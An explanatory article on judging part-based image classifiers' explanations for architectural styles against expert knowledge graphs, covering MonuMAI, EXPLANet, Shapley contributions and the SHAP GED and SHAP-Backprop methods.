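# Checking image classifiers' explanations against expert knowledge graphs

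## Part-based image classifiers and what a valid explanation is

A part-based image classifier first finds object parts, the nameable components of the thing pictured, and then infers the picture's class from them. Because the parts have names, the classifier can explain its answer in words, and a subject expert can check the explanation. Historic buildings are a convenient test case because art historians recognise the style of a facade by features such as its arches, columns and pediments.

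One such facade appears in a photograph of 16 February 2019 in the public gallery of MonuMAI (2019), a citizen-science project in Andalusia with a phone app for recognising monuments. The project's software detected a broken pediment (a gable over a door or window with a gap in its outline) and a rounded arch, each with 99% confidence. The gallery entry labels the pediment as Baroque and the arch as Renaissance or Baroque. A second model working from these two parts would probably classify the facade as Baroque, and its explanation could cite the pediment and the arch. An art historian checking the result will want to know whether the model really based its answer on these parts and whether they are the right parts to base it on.

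### How the two stages work

The first stage is the part detector, a neural network trained on photographs in which people have marked the parts. The MonuMAI app uses a common object detector, Faster R-CNN. According to *Competición CAEPIA-App* (Herrera, Martinez-Sevilla and colleagues, 2018), it sends back to the phone the photograph with bounding boxes drawn on it, which are rectangles that each enclose one part, and a list of labels, each with a detection confidence. This confidence is the probability that the detector gives to the part being present. It does not measure how much the part matters to the style. A detector can give a rounded arch a confidence of 99% even if several styles share that part.

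The second stage never receives the pixels. Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues (2021), in *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations*, built a classifier of this type, EXPLANet, which boils the boxes down to a short list of numbers, one for each kind of part. For each box it keeps only the most probable kind, and then it adds up the confidences:

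$$v = \sum_{m=1}^{M} p'_m$$

Here $M$ is the number of boxes, and $p'_m$ is the list of probabilities for box $m$ with every entry except the largest set to zero. Two rounded arches with confidences of 0.90 and 0.45 would give the entry for "rounded arch" a value of 1.35. Middling values are hard to interpret, as Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues admit, because a few confident detections and many doubtful ones can produce the same total. A small neural network then predicts the style from these totals.

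*Greybox XAI* (Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues, 2022) keeps even less information about the parts. It uses a one or a zero to record whether each kind of part is present, and a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into probabilities) predicts the style from this list. Both designs discard the position and size of the parts before the second stage, so the predicted style cannot depend on whether an arch frames the main door or a small window.

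Image classifiers are more often explained with a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the regions of the picture with the most influence on the score. In an example from Bennetot and colleagues, a heatmap from the popular method Grad-CAM is hottest around a rabbit's head, and viewers may take the reason to be the head itself, the colour of the muzzle, the eyes, or the strand of carrot in its mouth. A part-based explanation instead states that the picture shows a rabbit because it has droopy ears, a muzzle and fur. Of the two, only this one can be compared directly with an expert's list, because a heatmap leaves each viewer to name the feature that mattered. Bennetot and colleagues also cite earlier tests in which some of the most widely used heatmap methods were insensitive to the model and the data they were supposed to explain.

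Explanations based on named parts are also limited, because they start from the detector's list of parts and nothing in the design explains why the detector put a part on that list. Bennetot and colleagues concede this about their own system, which they describe as a transparent classifier that takes its inputs from an opaque detector.

### The MonuMAI dataset

Training both stages requires photographs labeled with their class and their parts, and few collections have both kinds of label. *WikiChurches* (2021), which presents a larger dataset of church buildings, names MonuMAI as the only other dataset that combines architectural styles with boxes around the characteristic elements.

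*MonuMAI* (Lamas, Tabik and colleagues, 2020) introduced the dataset together with the app. The version that Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues use has 1,092 photographs of historic facades, most from users' phones and the rest from the internet. Each shows a centred facade that fills most of the frame. Art experts labelled each photograph with one of four styles, giving 354 Baroque, 253 Hispanic-Muslim (the architecture of Islamic Spain), 247 Renaissance and 238 Gothic. They also marked 4,583 parts of fourteen kinds, about four per facade.

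The parts are unevenly distributed, with 898 lintelled doorways but only 47 trefoil arches. Three kinds of part that the experts treat as typical of both Renaissance and Baroque make up 43% of everything marked, so much of what the detector finds cannot separate those two styles. The single style label records only the predominant style, but Bennetot and colleagues point out that some facades have parts from several styles because builders altered them over time.

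More than one version of the dataset is in use. In the public release, three experts annotated 6,650 parts of fifteen kinds in 1,514 photographs, according to the *MonuMAI-Open Data* page of DaSCI, the Andalusian data-science institute that hosts the dataset. Bennetot and colleagues report about 1,500 photographs and fifteen kinds, the extra one being the Gothic pinnacle. Results from the two classifiers may therefore rest on different sets of pictures.

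### Contribution and the Shapley value

A part's contribution is how much its presence or absence raises or lowers the score of a class. In a logistic regression, this is the part's weight multiplied by its entry in the list. In a neural network, it is harder to find because the effect of one part can depend on which others are present. An arch may add a lot to the Baroque score of a bare facade but very little to that of a facade with a broken pediment.

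The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by averaging. It takes every order in which one could add the parts, notes how much the score changes when the part in question arrives, and averages the changes. For part $i$ the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ parts, $S$ is any group of parts that leaves out $i$, and $f(S)$ is the score of the class when only the parts in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$.

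Suppose the facade in the gallery has these hypothetical Baroque scores: 0.30 with neither part known, 0.40 with the rounded arch alone, 0.80 with the broken pediment alone, and 0.86 with both. If the arch comes first, it adds 0.10 and the pediment then adds 0.46. If the pediment comes first, it adds 0.50 and the arch then adds 0.06. The Shapley value is the average of a part's two contributions, which is 0.08 for the arch and 0.48 for the pediment. These values sum to 0.56, the rise from 0.30 to 0.86, so the method divides the whole change in the score between the two parts.

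In practice, the network needs a number as input for every kind of part, so an unknown part is usually handled by averaging the score over the values that the part might have had. The number of groups also grows quickly, and fourteen parts already give 16,384. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues use Kernel SHAP, a standard algorithm that estimates Shapley values for any model using only the model's inputs and outputs.

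Their figures for one facade show that a part's contribution can differ greatly from its detection confidence. Rounded arches have the highest entry on the list, 1.35, but contribute just 0.03 to the Baroque score and nothing to the other three. The detector found no broken pediment, and that absence lowers the Baroque score by 0.16 and raises the Renaissance score by 0.14. An explanation that lists only the visible parts would omit the factor that most favored Renaissance over Baroque.

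### Three questions about a stated reason

To judge whether the reasons are good, a computer needs the expert's knowledge in a form it can compare with them. An expert knowledge graph provides this as a set of triples, each linking two things by a relation. In the MonuMAI case, the triples record which parts are typical of which style. Bennetot and colleagues write one of them as (horseshoe arch, isPartOf, Hispanic-Muslim monument). Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues add that a part should count against any style the graph does not connect it to.

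The art historian's doubts about a stated reason now divide into three questions:

1. Is the named part in the image?
2. Did it drive the prediction?
3. Does the expert graph link it to that class?

The answer to any one of these questions can be "no" while the answers to the other two are "yes". Suppose the detector finds a horseshoe arch on a facade that has only rounded ones. The second stage uses this detection to classify the facade as "Hispanic-Muslim", and the graph does link horseshoe arches to that style. The reasoning is sound, but it starts from a part that isn't there. Bennetot and colleagues show a real error that began this way. On one facade, their detector marked kinds of part that the human annotators had not, and the classifier then predicted the wrong style.

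The triangular pediment shows that a part can be present and approved by the experts yet barely affect the prediction. It is the third most common part in the version of the dataset with 1,092 photographs, and the expert graph links it to Renaissance. But its largest weight for any style in the Greybox classifier is 0.03 in absolute value, while an ogee arch (a pointed arch with S-shaped sides) has a weight of −0.38 for Renaissance. Bennetot and colleagues call the triangular pediment "almost useless in the prediction". If the classifier labels a facade Renaissance and the explanation cites its triangular pediment, the historian will see the pediment and accept the explanation, although the classifier would almost certainly have given the same answer without it.

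Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues found that flat arches counted towards Renaissance in their classifier, while the experts' graph links them only to Hispanic-Muslim buildings. If a facade has a flat arch, an explanation that cites it as evidence for Renaissance correctly identifies the part and its influence on the classifier, but still contradicts the graph. The mismatch alone does not show whether the classifier has picked up a quirk of the photographs or the graph is missing a link.

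### Faithfulness and expert agreement

The second and third questions correspond to two properties that are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what produced the model's prediction. Expert agreement, often called plausibility in the research literature, is how well the explanation's reasons match those an expert would give. An art historian can judge expert agreement by reading the explanation and looking at the facade, but judging faithfulness requires access to the model, or at least experiments on it.

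Bennetot and colleagues make room for both in their account of what a "good" explanation is. They set three criteria: objectivity, intrinsicality and validity.

An explanation is objective if different people with the same background will understand it in the same way. The formal definition requires only that it contain symbols or relationships. The sentence about the rabbit's ears meets this requirement, but the heatmap does not. The requirement is weak, because any caption meets it, even a false one.

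Intrinsicality is the criterion closest to faithfulness. An explanation is intrinsic if it depends only on the inputs, parameters and operations of the model it explains. The weights of a logistic regression meet this criterion because they are the model's own parameters. LIME, a well-known explanation method, does not meet it. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simpler model to those outputs near the original input. It then explains the simpler model. Bennetot and colleagues place SHAP in the same family of methods, so by their standard the contributions that Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues calculate would also describe a simpler model instead of the original.

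An explanation that passes can still mislead, however. A sentence that lists every detected part that has a positive weight for the predicted style uses only information from the model, but it can still leave the reader thinking that the triangular pediment mattered. Greybox prints the weight beside each part in its sentences, which helps if the reader looks at the numbers.

In *Greybox XAI*, an explanation is valid if it belongs to the set of explanations that an expert in the field would give. "It is a rabbit because it has droopy ears and long fur" is valid, and "because it has a carrot" is not. Bennetot and colleagues also require explanations to be complete, with enough features to distinguish the class from others. The fact that rabbits come in different colours, for example, doesn't help identify one. In their examples the expert looks at the picture, which would also involve checking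 whether the part is there. Their proposed check only compares the classifier's weights with an expert knowledge base, without using the image, so they have to add the condition that the detector has found the parts correctly.

Suppose a classifier has seen so many rabbits with carrots that it now relies on the carrot. The faithful explanation, "because it has a carrot", is then invalid by the Greybox definition, while "because it has droopy ears" is valid even though the classifier didn't rely on the ears. Bennetot and colleagues want validity to show that a model is right for the right reasons, but a test of expert agreement alone would favor the droopy-ears explanation, which hides the classifier's reliance on the carrot. It makes more sense to call an explanation valid only when it is faithful and experts accept it. "Valid" has that meaning from here on, except in discussions of the Greybox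 definition itself.

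## How expert knowledge graphs are built and what they leave out

The expert knowledge graph for MonuMAI has only 17 links, each marking one of the fourteen parts as typical of one of the four styles. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues judge their classifier against these links, so a gap in the graph can make a good reason look like an error.

### The MonuMAI graph

When the project began in 2018, Herrera and colleagues wrote that no taxonomy of the relations between architectural styles existed. Lamas and colleagues later proposed one based on art historians' knowledge and designed the dataset around it. The art historian José Policarpo Cruz of the University of Granada co-wrote both papers and the paper on EXPLANet, so the classifier and the standard for judging it come from overlapping teams.

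Lamas and colleagues used the graph as a design tool but did not include it in the model. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues used it in training and evaluation, and dropped a level of the original graph that described characteristics of the parts. The table shows their version of the graph, with +1 where the experts link a part to a style and −1 where they do not. The descriptions follow the glossary in MonuMAI's *The Why of the Art*, a guide on the project's website.

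| Part | Description | Hispanic-Muslim | Gothic | Renaissance | Baroque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horseshoe arch | Curve continues below the semicircle | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Lobed arch | Several small curves side by side | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Flat arch | Straight lintel of wedge-shaped stones | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Pointed arch | Two curves that meet in a point | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Ogee arch | S-shaped sides that meet in a point | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
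| Trefoil arch | Three lobes | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Triangular pediment | Triangular gable | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Segmental pediment | Gable with a curved top | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Serliana | Arched opening between two flat-topped ones | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Porthole | Round or oval window | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Lintelled doorway | Doorway with a straight top | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Rounded arch | Semicircle | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
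| Broken pediment | Gable whose sides do not meet | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Solomonic column | Column with a spiral shaft | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The experts link portholes, lintelled doorways and rounded arches to both Renaissance and Baroque, and every other part to a single style. This leaves five kinds of part that distinguish Renaissance from Baroque. Triangular pediments, segmental pediments and serlianas are linked to Renaissance, and broken pediments and Solomonic columns to Baroque.

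The graph omits many features that historians use. It has no entry for the rectangular moulding around an Islamic arch, Gothic buttresses, the classical orders of Renaissance columns or the curved entablatures of the Baroque, all of which the guide mentions. A rose window is a circular opening found mostly in medieval buildings, but the nearest entry is the porthole. If the detector reports a rose window as a porthole, the graph will count it towards Renaissance and Baroque. The guide also covers two further styles, Neoclassical and Mudejar. Mudejar builders used Islamic forms, including lobed arches, on Christian buildings, but the graph links lobed arches only to the Hispanic-Muslim style.

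Adding even one kind of part can change the balance between styles. In the public release described in DaSCI's *OD-MonuMAI*, Gothic pinnacles alone raise Gothic's share of marked parts from 12.5% to 17.1%. The front page of the MonuMAI website now gives a count of 18 architectural elements.

### From links to plus and minus ones

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues fill every gap in the graph with a second relation, "is not typical of", so that each of the fourteen parts is linked to all four styles. The experts supplied only 17 of the resulting 56 entries, and the other 39 are −1 by default.

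Logicians call this a closed-world assumption, which means that anything missing from the record counts as false. It would be reasonable if each part were almost exclusive to its styles. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues say that a part "should almost not appear" on facades of other styles, but the published counts suggest that triangular pediments often do. DaSCI lists 743 triangular pediments and gives a "repetition ratio" of 2.07 for them. If this is the average number per photograph that has any, about 359 photographs show a triangular pediment. Only 312 photographs show Renaissance facades, so at least 47 facades of other styles would have one too. On each of those facades, the pediment counts as evidence against the correct style. This may also be why the Greybox classifier gave triangular pediments almost no weight.

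Architectural history makes such overlaps likely. According to MonuMAI, early Renaissance buildings can retain Gothic features such as large buttresses, and early 17th-century Baroque still followed the style of the Escorial, the 16th-century royal monastery near Madrid.

The flat arch may be another case. It is a type of lintel, so it is closely related to the lintelled doorway, but the graph places the flat arch under Hispanic-Muslim and the lintelled doorway under Renaissance and Baroque. That could be why EXPLANet counted flat arches towards Renaissance, although the detector may have confused the two parts.

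The encoding also gives every link the same strength. A Solomonic column, which indicates only Baroque, counts as much for Baroque as a rounded arch, which fits Renaissance equally well. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues report, however, that a single part, such as a broken pediment, defines some monuments, and that the trained classifier learned to give that part more importance than the others. The table cannot express combinations either, such as two parts that indicate a style only when they occur together.

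### The graph as a classifier

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues tested how well the graph can classify facades by itself. They kept the part detector and the list of confidence totals from EXPLANet, but replaced the trained second stage with a sum. For each style, the sum includes the totals of the parts that the experts link to it:

$$\text{confidence}_k(I) = \sum_{j=1}^{l} \frac{1 + KG_{k,j}}{2}\, v_j(I)$$

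Here $I$ is the image, $k$ is the style, $j$ is one of the $l$ kinds of part, $v_j$ is the confidence total for that kind of part, and $KG_{k,j}$ is the table entry for style $k$ and part $j$. The fraction turns +1 into 1 and −1 into 0, so a part adds either its full total or nothing. The classifier scales the four sums to add up to 1 and chooses the style with the largest sum.

This method classified 54.79% of the test photographs correctly, or about 120 out of 219. Always answering "Baroque", the most common style, would be right about a third of the time. EXPLANet reached 86.8% with the Faster R-CNN detector and 90.4% with another detector, RetinaNet. ResNet-101, a standard image classifier that does not use parts, reached 84.9%. Detection errors cannot explain most of the gap between this method and EXPLANet, because EXPLANet used the same detectors.

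The formula cannot separate Renaissance from Baroque on the facade whose Shapley values Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues published. Only two of the values are above zero: 1.35 for rounded arches and 0.20 for a trefoil arch. The formula therefore gives 1.35 to both Renaissance and Baroque, 0.20 to Gothic and nothing to Hispanic-Muslim. Renaissance and Baroque will tie on any facade where the detector finds none of the five parts that separate them. EXPLANet could break the tie because it had learned that the absence of a broken pediment favours Renaissance. In the formula, an absent part has a total of zero, so it cannot affect the result.

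The sum also favours styles whose parts appear often. In the 1,092-photograph version of the dataset, 61% of all marked parts count towards Renaissance and 55% towards Baroque, but only 15% count towards Hispanic-Muslim and 11% towards Gothic. If a Gothic facade has one pointed arch and two lintelled doorways, each detected with a confidence of 0.9, Gothic gets 0.9, while Renaissance and Baroque get 1.8 each.

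Subtracting the totals of untypical parts, instead of ignoring them, would not change the ranking of styles. Each style's new score would be twice its old score minus the total for all parts on the facade, and that total is the same for every style.

"Typical" describes how common a part is within a style, but a classifier needs a measure of how strongly the part indicates that style rather than another. If nine out of ten Renaissance facades and nine out of ten Baroque facades had a rounded arch, the arch would be typical of both styles and useless for choosing between them. A decision rule also has to settle conflicts between parts that point to different styles. Art historians can do this, but the graph does not record how. The low accuracy is therefore no reason to think that the 17 links are wrong. But an accurate classifier has to weigh the parts in ways the graph does not specify,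 so the graph can be used to check the direction of a part's influence but not its size.

### Ambiguous names in PASCAL-Part

A graph can also fail because of the names it uses. For the PASCAL-Part dataset, annotators outlined the parts of animals, people, vehicles and household objects in photographs. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues took a curated version, which came with its own graph, and kept the 1,448 photographs that had a single labelled object. There are 20 classes and 44 kinds of part. The curators had merged some of the original labels, so "upper arm" and "lower arm" both became "arm".

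The graph links "leg" to people and to six kinds of animal, including sheep. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues describe a picture of a person in which the detector also finds a sheep's legs in the background. The classifier may count the sheep's legs as evidence for "person", and comparing its explanation with the graph won't reveal the mistake, because the graph links legs to people too.

Some classes have no distinguishing parts. Cars and buses share the same seven parts, and sheep and cows share the same nine. Every part listed for cats is also listed for dogs, so no part is evidence for a cat over a dog. Sofas, chairs, boats and dining tables each have only one part, the object itself, so a circular explanation that identifies a chair by the presence of a chair would match the graph perfectly.

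EXPLANet was more accurate than the standard classifier on MonuMAI but less accurate on this dataset, where its Faster R-CNN version scored 82.4% and ResNet-101 scored 87.2%. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues think the main reason for the lower accuracy is that the images contain useful information that the part names leave out. They also conclude that their score for agreement with the graph does not reflect reality on this dataset.

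They suggest splitting "leg" into human and animal legs, or using separate relations for human and animal parts. Either change would stop a sheep's leg from counting as evidence for "person", if the detector could learn the difference. Neither would help tell a sheep from a cow or a car from a bus.

### A richer ontology for MonuMAI

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues also tried to add structure to the MonuMAI graph by rewriting it as an ontology, a formal vocabulary of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them. They wrote it in OWL2, a standard ontology language. In it, a facade has any number of architectural elements and exactly one style, and each element is typical of certain styles. They also sorted the elements into groups such as arches and windows. Experts could then have added geometric rules, for example that an arch probably sits higher than a column.

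With this structure, classifying a facade becomes link prediction, which means predicting which style the facade should be linked to. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues report that the approach was unsuccessful but give no figures. They explain that their knowledge of the styles is "rather flat", with little hierarchy for an ontology to use, and they went back to the simple graph.

The failure is weak evidence about whether richer expert knowledge would help, because the ontology contained new categories but hardly any new facts about buildings. Nobody wrote the geometric rules, which would have needed more work from architecture experts. EXPLANet would also have needed a different design to use them, since it discards the positions of the parts before the second stage.

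### Reference knowledge from other sources

Writing the MonuMAI graph by hand was manageable because the dataset is small. Larger datasets may have hundreds of classes, and experts may not have time to describe them all, so researchers have looked for ways to obtain the knowledge automatically.

One option is to extract a knowledge base from the training data, as Bennetot and colleagues do, using it to train their logistic regression. Such a knowledge base can record that triangular pediments occur on facades of several styles, which the experts' graph leaves out. But it does not separate rules of architecture from coincidences in the dataset, so a classifier that has learned a coincidence will agree with it.

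Concept induction, which Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues list among the possible aids, adds outside knowledge. The method takes positive examples, negative examples and a hierarchy of classes, then searches for a description that fits as many of the positive examples and as few of the negative ones as possible. Suppose the positive examples are photographs that a classifier labels "kitchen". The objects in them include ovens, kettles and toasters, but no single object appears in all of them. The hierarchy places all three under "kitchen appliance", so the method can return "contains a kitchen appliance".

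The result depends heavily on the hierarchy. *Wikipedia Knowledge Graph for Explainable AI* (2020), by Md Kamruzzaman Sarker, Pascal Hitzler and colleagues, uses Wikipedia's categories because they cover far more subjects than a team of experts could. However, a category hierarchy mostly records which things are kinds of other things. It can classify a carrot as a root vegetable, but it doesn't indicate whether root vegetables are a good reason to call something a rabbit. If most of the rabbit photographs include carrots, concept induction may well return "contains a root vegetable", which would be a useful finding about the classifier but a poor standard for judging it.

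Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, can also write class definitions. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 VL 8B and LLaMA 4 Scout. In each trial, the model received one or five labelled photographs for each of two to four classes, plus a new photograph to classify. The photographs came from four standard datasets of flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects.

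The researchers compared five kinds of answer, from a bare label to a set of formal axioms. For the axioms, the model had to define each class by visual features that were necessary, sufficient, or both. It then listed the features in the new photograph and derived the class from the definitions. Such axioms could specify whether a feature is enough by itself to identify the class and whether its absence rules the class out, which the word "typical" leaves unclear.

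The models did not write axioms well. A separate language model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, scored the answers from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. Axioms scored 2.31 for covering the main features of the image and 2.97 for logical coherence, while explanations in ordinary prose scored 3.62 and 4.84. Axioms still scored 4.40 for avoiding false claims about the image, so their main faults were leaving out important features and failing to form a sound argument. To check the scoring, three researchers scored 192 answers, and their scores correlated with GPT-5-thinking-mini's at above 0.60 on six of the nine qualities.

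Average accuracy fell from 93.8% for bare labels to 90.1% for axioms, mostly because of one model. Qwen3 VL 8B dropped from 95.1% to 83.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost less than one percentage point and LLaMA 4 Scout gained slightly. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues nevertheless take the average fall as evidence that having to explain makes prediction harder.

These axioms scored low, but their more basic weakness as reference knowledge is that no expert wrote or approved them, and the study did not compare them with expert definitions. They also depend on which classes are in the trial. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues point out that a coat marking may distinguish one breed of pet from the others shown without defining the breed in general. When a model writes the axioms and the prediction in the same answer, the axioms are not an independent check on that prediction.

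### Incomplete graphs and experts who disagree

Expert graphs also have a problem with independence, because they combine several people's opinions into one list. DaSCI's documentation of the public MonuMAI dataset gives a single set of links and does not show where its three annotators differed. Each entry can only be +1 or −1, so any disagreement has to be resolved before the comparison starts. Suppose two of three historians consider the flat arch typical of Renaissance architecture. A majority vote makes the entry +1, and EXPLANet's use of flat arches as evidence for Renaissance counts as correct. If one of the two changes their mind, the entry becomes −1 and the same behaviour counts as an error.

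Values between −1 and +1 would preserve the doubt. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues define the entries as $+t$ or $-t$ and set $t$ to 1, so letting $t$ vary by link would be a modest change. A two-to-one vote in favour of a link could become +⅓, and a zero could mark a link that the experts never considered. OWL already allows for unconsidered links, because it treats a statement missing from an ontology as unknown, not false.

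Data can also be used to adjust the experts' rules. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues describe a method by Alessandro Daniele and Luciano Serafini that gives each rule an adjustable weight, so that training can weaken a rule that does not fit the data. This makes sense if the aim is accuracy, but it is riskier if the graph is supposed to test the classifier, because a misleading pattern in the photographs could distort both the classifier and the graph used to judge it.

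A safer use of the data is to show experts the mismatches between the classifier and the graph. For the flat arch, a historian could look at the Renaissance facades on which the classifier relied on that part. If the detector had mislabelled ordinary lintelled doorways as flat arches, it would need correcting. If the flat arches were real, the historian could check whether they are also common on Renaissance buildings outside the dataset. If they are, the graph needs another link; if not, the classifier has probably learned a quirk of the dataset. This review would miss any error in the graph that the classifier has also learned, because it would produce no mismatch.

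## Measuring agreement between a model and the expert graph

X-NeSyL, a method by Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues that includes EXPLANet, automates the search for mismatches between a classifier and an expert graph. Its SHAP GED score counts the differences between the experts' links and the links the classifier appears to use. A training procedure, SHAP-Backprop, then tries to reduce those differences by correcting the part detector.

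### From contributions to an attribution graph

EXPLANet by itself learns from photographs labelled with their style and parts, without using the experts' links, so nothing in its design prevents a horseshoe arch from raising its score for Gothic. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues apply Kernel SHAP only to the small network that predicts the style from the confidence totals, so the contributions describe the step from parts to style, not the step from pixels to parts. With fourteen kinds of part and four styles, every photograph has 56 contributions, one for each entry in the experts' table.

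The researchers first compared contributions and links by eye. They calculated the contributions for every photograph in the validation set, which was kept out of training, and drew a chart for each style. Each row of a chart shows one kind of part, and each dot is one photograph. The dot's position shows the contribution, and its colour shows whether the part's total was high or low. If the classifier has learned the experts' rules, photographs with high totals for pointed arches will be on the positive side of the Gothic chart and on the negative side of the others. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues saw few conflicts with the expert graph, apart from cases such as the flat arch counting towards Renaissance.

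To score individual photographs, they convert the 56 contributions into an attribution graph. The algorithm starts with an empty graph and goes through every pair of a part and a style. It adds an edge between the two in the following cases:

| Part's confidence total | Contribution above zero | Contribution below zero |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 (part counts as detected) | Edge | No edge |
| 0.05 or lower (part counts as absent) | No edge | Edge |

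The classifier is using pointed arches as evidence for Gothic if the Gothic score rises when the detector finds one, or falls when one is absent. Both cases produce the same edge between pointed arches and Gothic. The algorithm covers all four styles, not just the predicted one.

A classifier might lower the Gothic score when a pointed arch is present, or raise it when there is none. Either behaviour would reverse the experts' rule, but both fall into the "no edge" cells of the table.

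The fixed threshold can also create errors that the classifier did not make. A Shapley value compares a part's total with the totals it might have had, so a weak detection of a common part can have the same effect as an absence. For example, lintelled doorways are common in MonuMAI, at about 0.8 per photograph. If the detector gives a doorway a total of only 0.20, the algorithm treats the doorway as detected because the total is above 0.05. But 0.20 is also well below the usual total, so a classifier that correctly associates doorways with Renaissance and Baroque may lower those two scores and raise Gothic. The algorithm would then add an edge between lintelled doorways and Gothic, which contradicts the expert graph.

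### One facade worked through

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues published all the contributions for one facade, the one on which rounded arches have a total of 1.35 and a trefoil arch has 0.20. The detector found no other parts. The contributions to the Renaissance score add up to about 0.38. Only 0.04 of this comes from a part that the detector found, the trefoil arch, which the experts link to Gothic. The other 0.34 comes from absent parts, including 0.14 from the lack of a broken pediment. (The two sums, 0.38 and 0.34, are arithmetic from the published values.)

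Judging by the contributions, the predicted style was probably Renaissance. About 23% of the photographs in the dataset show Renaissance facades. If the classifier's average Renaissance score is close to that share, adding 0.38 brings it to about 0.61, more than the other three styles could have combined.

The rounded arches have by far the largest total, but they add nothing to the Renaissance score. The classifier chose Renaissance mostly because the facade lacked parts that would have pointed to another style. If the app showed this facade labeled "Renaissance" with boxes around its arches, a visitor would assume the arches were the reason. An art historian would probably accept that explanation too, because the experts link rounded arches to Renaissance.

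The table shows what the algorithm does with five of the 56 pairs.

| Part and style | Confidence total | Contribution | Edge in the attribution graph | Link in the expert graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded arch, Baroque | 1.35 | +0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| Rounded arch, Renaissance | 1.35 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Trefoil arch, Renaissance | 0.20 | +0.04 | Yes | No |
| Broken pediment, Baroque | 0 | −0.16 | Yes | Yes |
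| Broken pediment, Renaissance | 0 | +0.14 | No | No |

The attribution graph includes the trefoil arch's 0.04 but none of the 0.34 that Renaissance gained from absent parts, because an absent part gets an edge only when its contribution is negative. Someone who looked only at the edges would correctly conclude that the classifier took a Gothic arch as evidence for Renaissance, but would miss that the arch accounts for only about a tenth of what Renaissance gained.

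### One wrong edge or three edits

The next step is to compare the attribution graph with the expert graph. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues found that graph edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one graph into another, did not work well when applied directly. The expert graph always has all fourteen parts, while the number of parts in the attribution graph varies from photograph to photograph. They therefore cut the expert graph down to the parts and styles that occur in the attribution graph, a step they call projection. The two graphs then have the same nodes and can differ only in their edges.

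For the facade above, the experts would reject only the edge between the trefoil arch and Renaissance, but turning the attribution graph into the projected graph takes three edits. One deletes that edge, and the other two add edges that the experts drew and the attribution graph lacks, such as the one between rounded arches and Renaissance.

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues describe their score in both ways. They define it as the graph edit distance between the attribution graph and the projection, which would be three for the facade. They also write that the procedure amounts to counting the "wrong" edges, meaning the parts that should not be there given the predicted style. That count is one for the facade.

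A count of wrong edges measures how often the classifier uses a part in a way that contradicts the experts. The full edit distance also adds an error whenever the classifier does not use a link that the experts consider typical. These missing-edge errors are more debatable. For example, rounded arches fit Baroque as well as Renaissance, so it may be sensible for a classifier to give them no weight for Renaissance, but the full distance would still count the missing edge as an error.

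Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues report average scores close to one per photograph, which are easier to reach if only wrong edges count. Under the full distance, every rounded arch, porthole or lintelled doorway in the attribution graph needs edges to both Renaissance and Baroque to match the expert graph, and these three kinds make up a large share of the marked parts. This makes the wrong-edge reading more likely, though it does not prove it. Under either reading, a lower score means closer agreement, although Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues write at one point that they expect training to increase the score.

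### SHAP-Backprop

SHAP-Backprop uses the disagreements during training. It first measures how strongly each contribution contradicts the expert graph, using what Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues call a misattribution function:

$$\beta_{i,k,j} = \max\bigl(0,\; -KG_{k,j}\, S_{i,k,j}\bigr)$$

Here $S_{i,k,j}$ is the contribution of part $j$ to style $k$ in photograph $i$, and $KG_{k,j}$ is the expert entry, +1 or −1. If the contribution and the entry have the same sign, the product inside the brackets is negative and the misattribution is zero. If the signs differ, the misattribution equals the size of the contribution. It cannot exceed 1, because the scores are probabilities and no part can change a probability by more than 1.

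The procedure then turns the misattribution into a weight on the detector's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Faster R-CNN's loss has two terms. One covers the search for regions that might contain a part, and the other covers the name and position of each box. SHAP-Backprop changes only the second term, by multiplying the error for each box by a weight. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues tried a linear and an exponential version:

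$$\alpha = 1 + h\beta \qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha = e^{h\beta}$$

They set the constant $h$ to 1. The weight depends on the part's contribution to the photograph's true style, whatever style the classifier predicted.

Suppose the facade above really is Renaissance. The trefoil arch contributes +0.04 to that style, but the expert entry is −1, so the misattribution is 0.04. The linear weight is then 1.04, so errors on the trefoil arch's box count 4% more than usual. The exponential weight is 1.041. The two weights differ noticeably only when the contradiction is large. At the maximum misattribution of 1, the linear weight is 2 and the exponential weight is about 2.72.

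Each version can weight single boxes or whole photographs, so there are four weightings. Whole-photograph weighting applies the largest weight of any part to every box. On this facade, the boxes around the rounded arches would also get a weight of 1.04, although their contributions do not contradict the graph.

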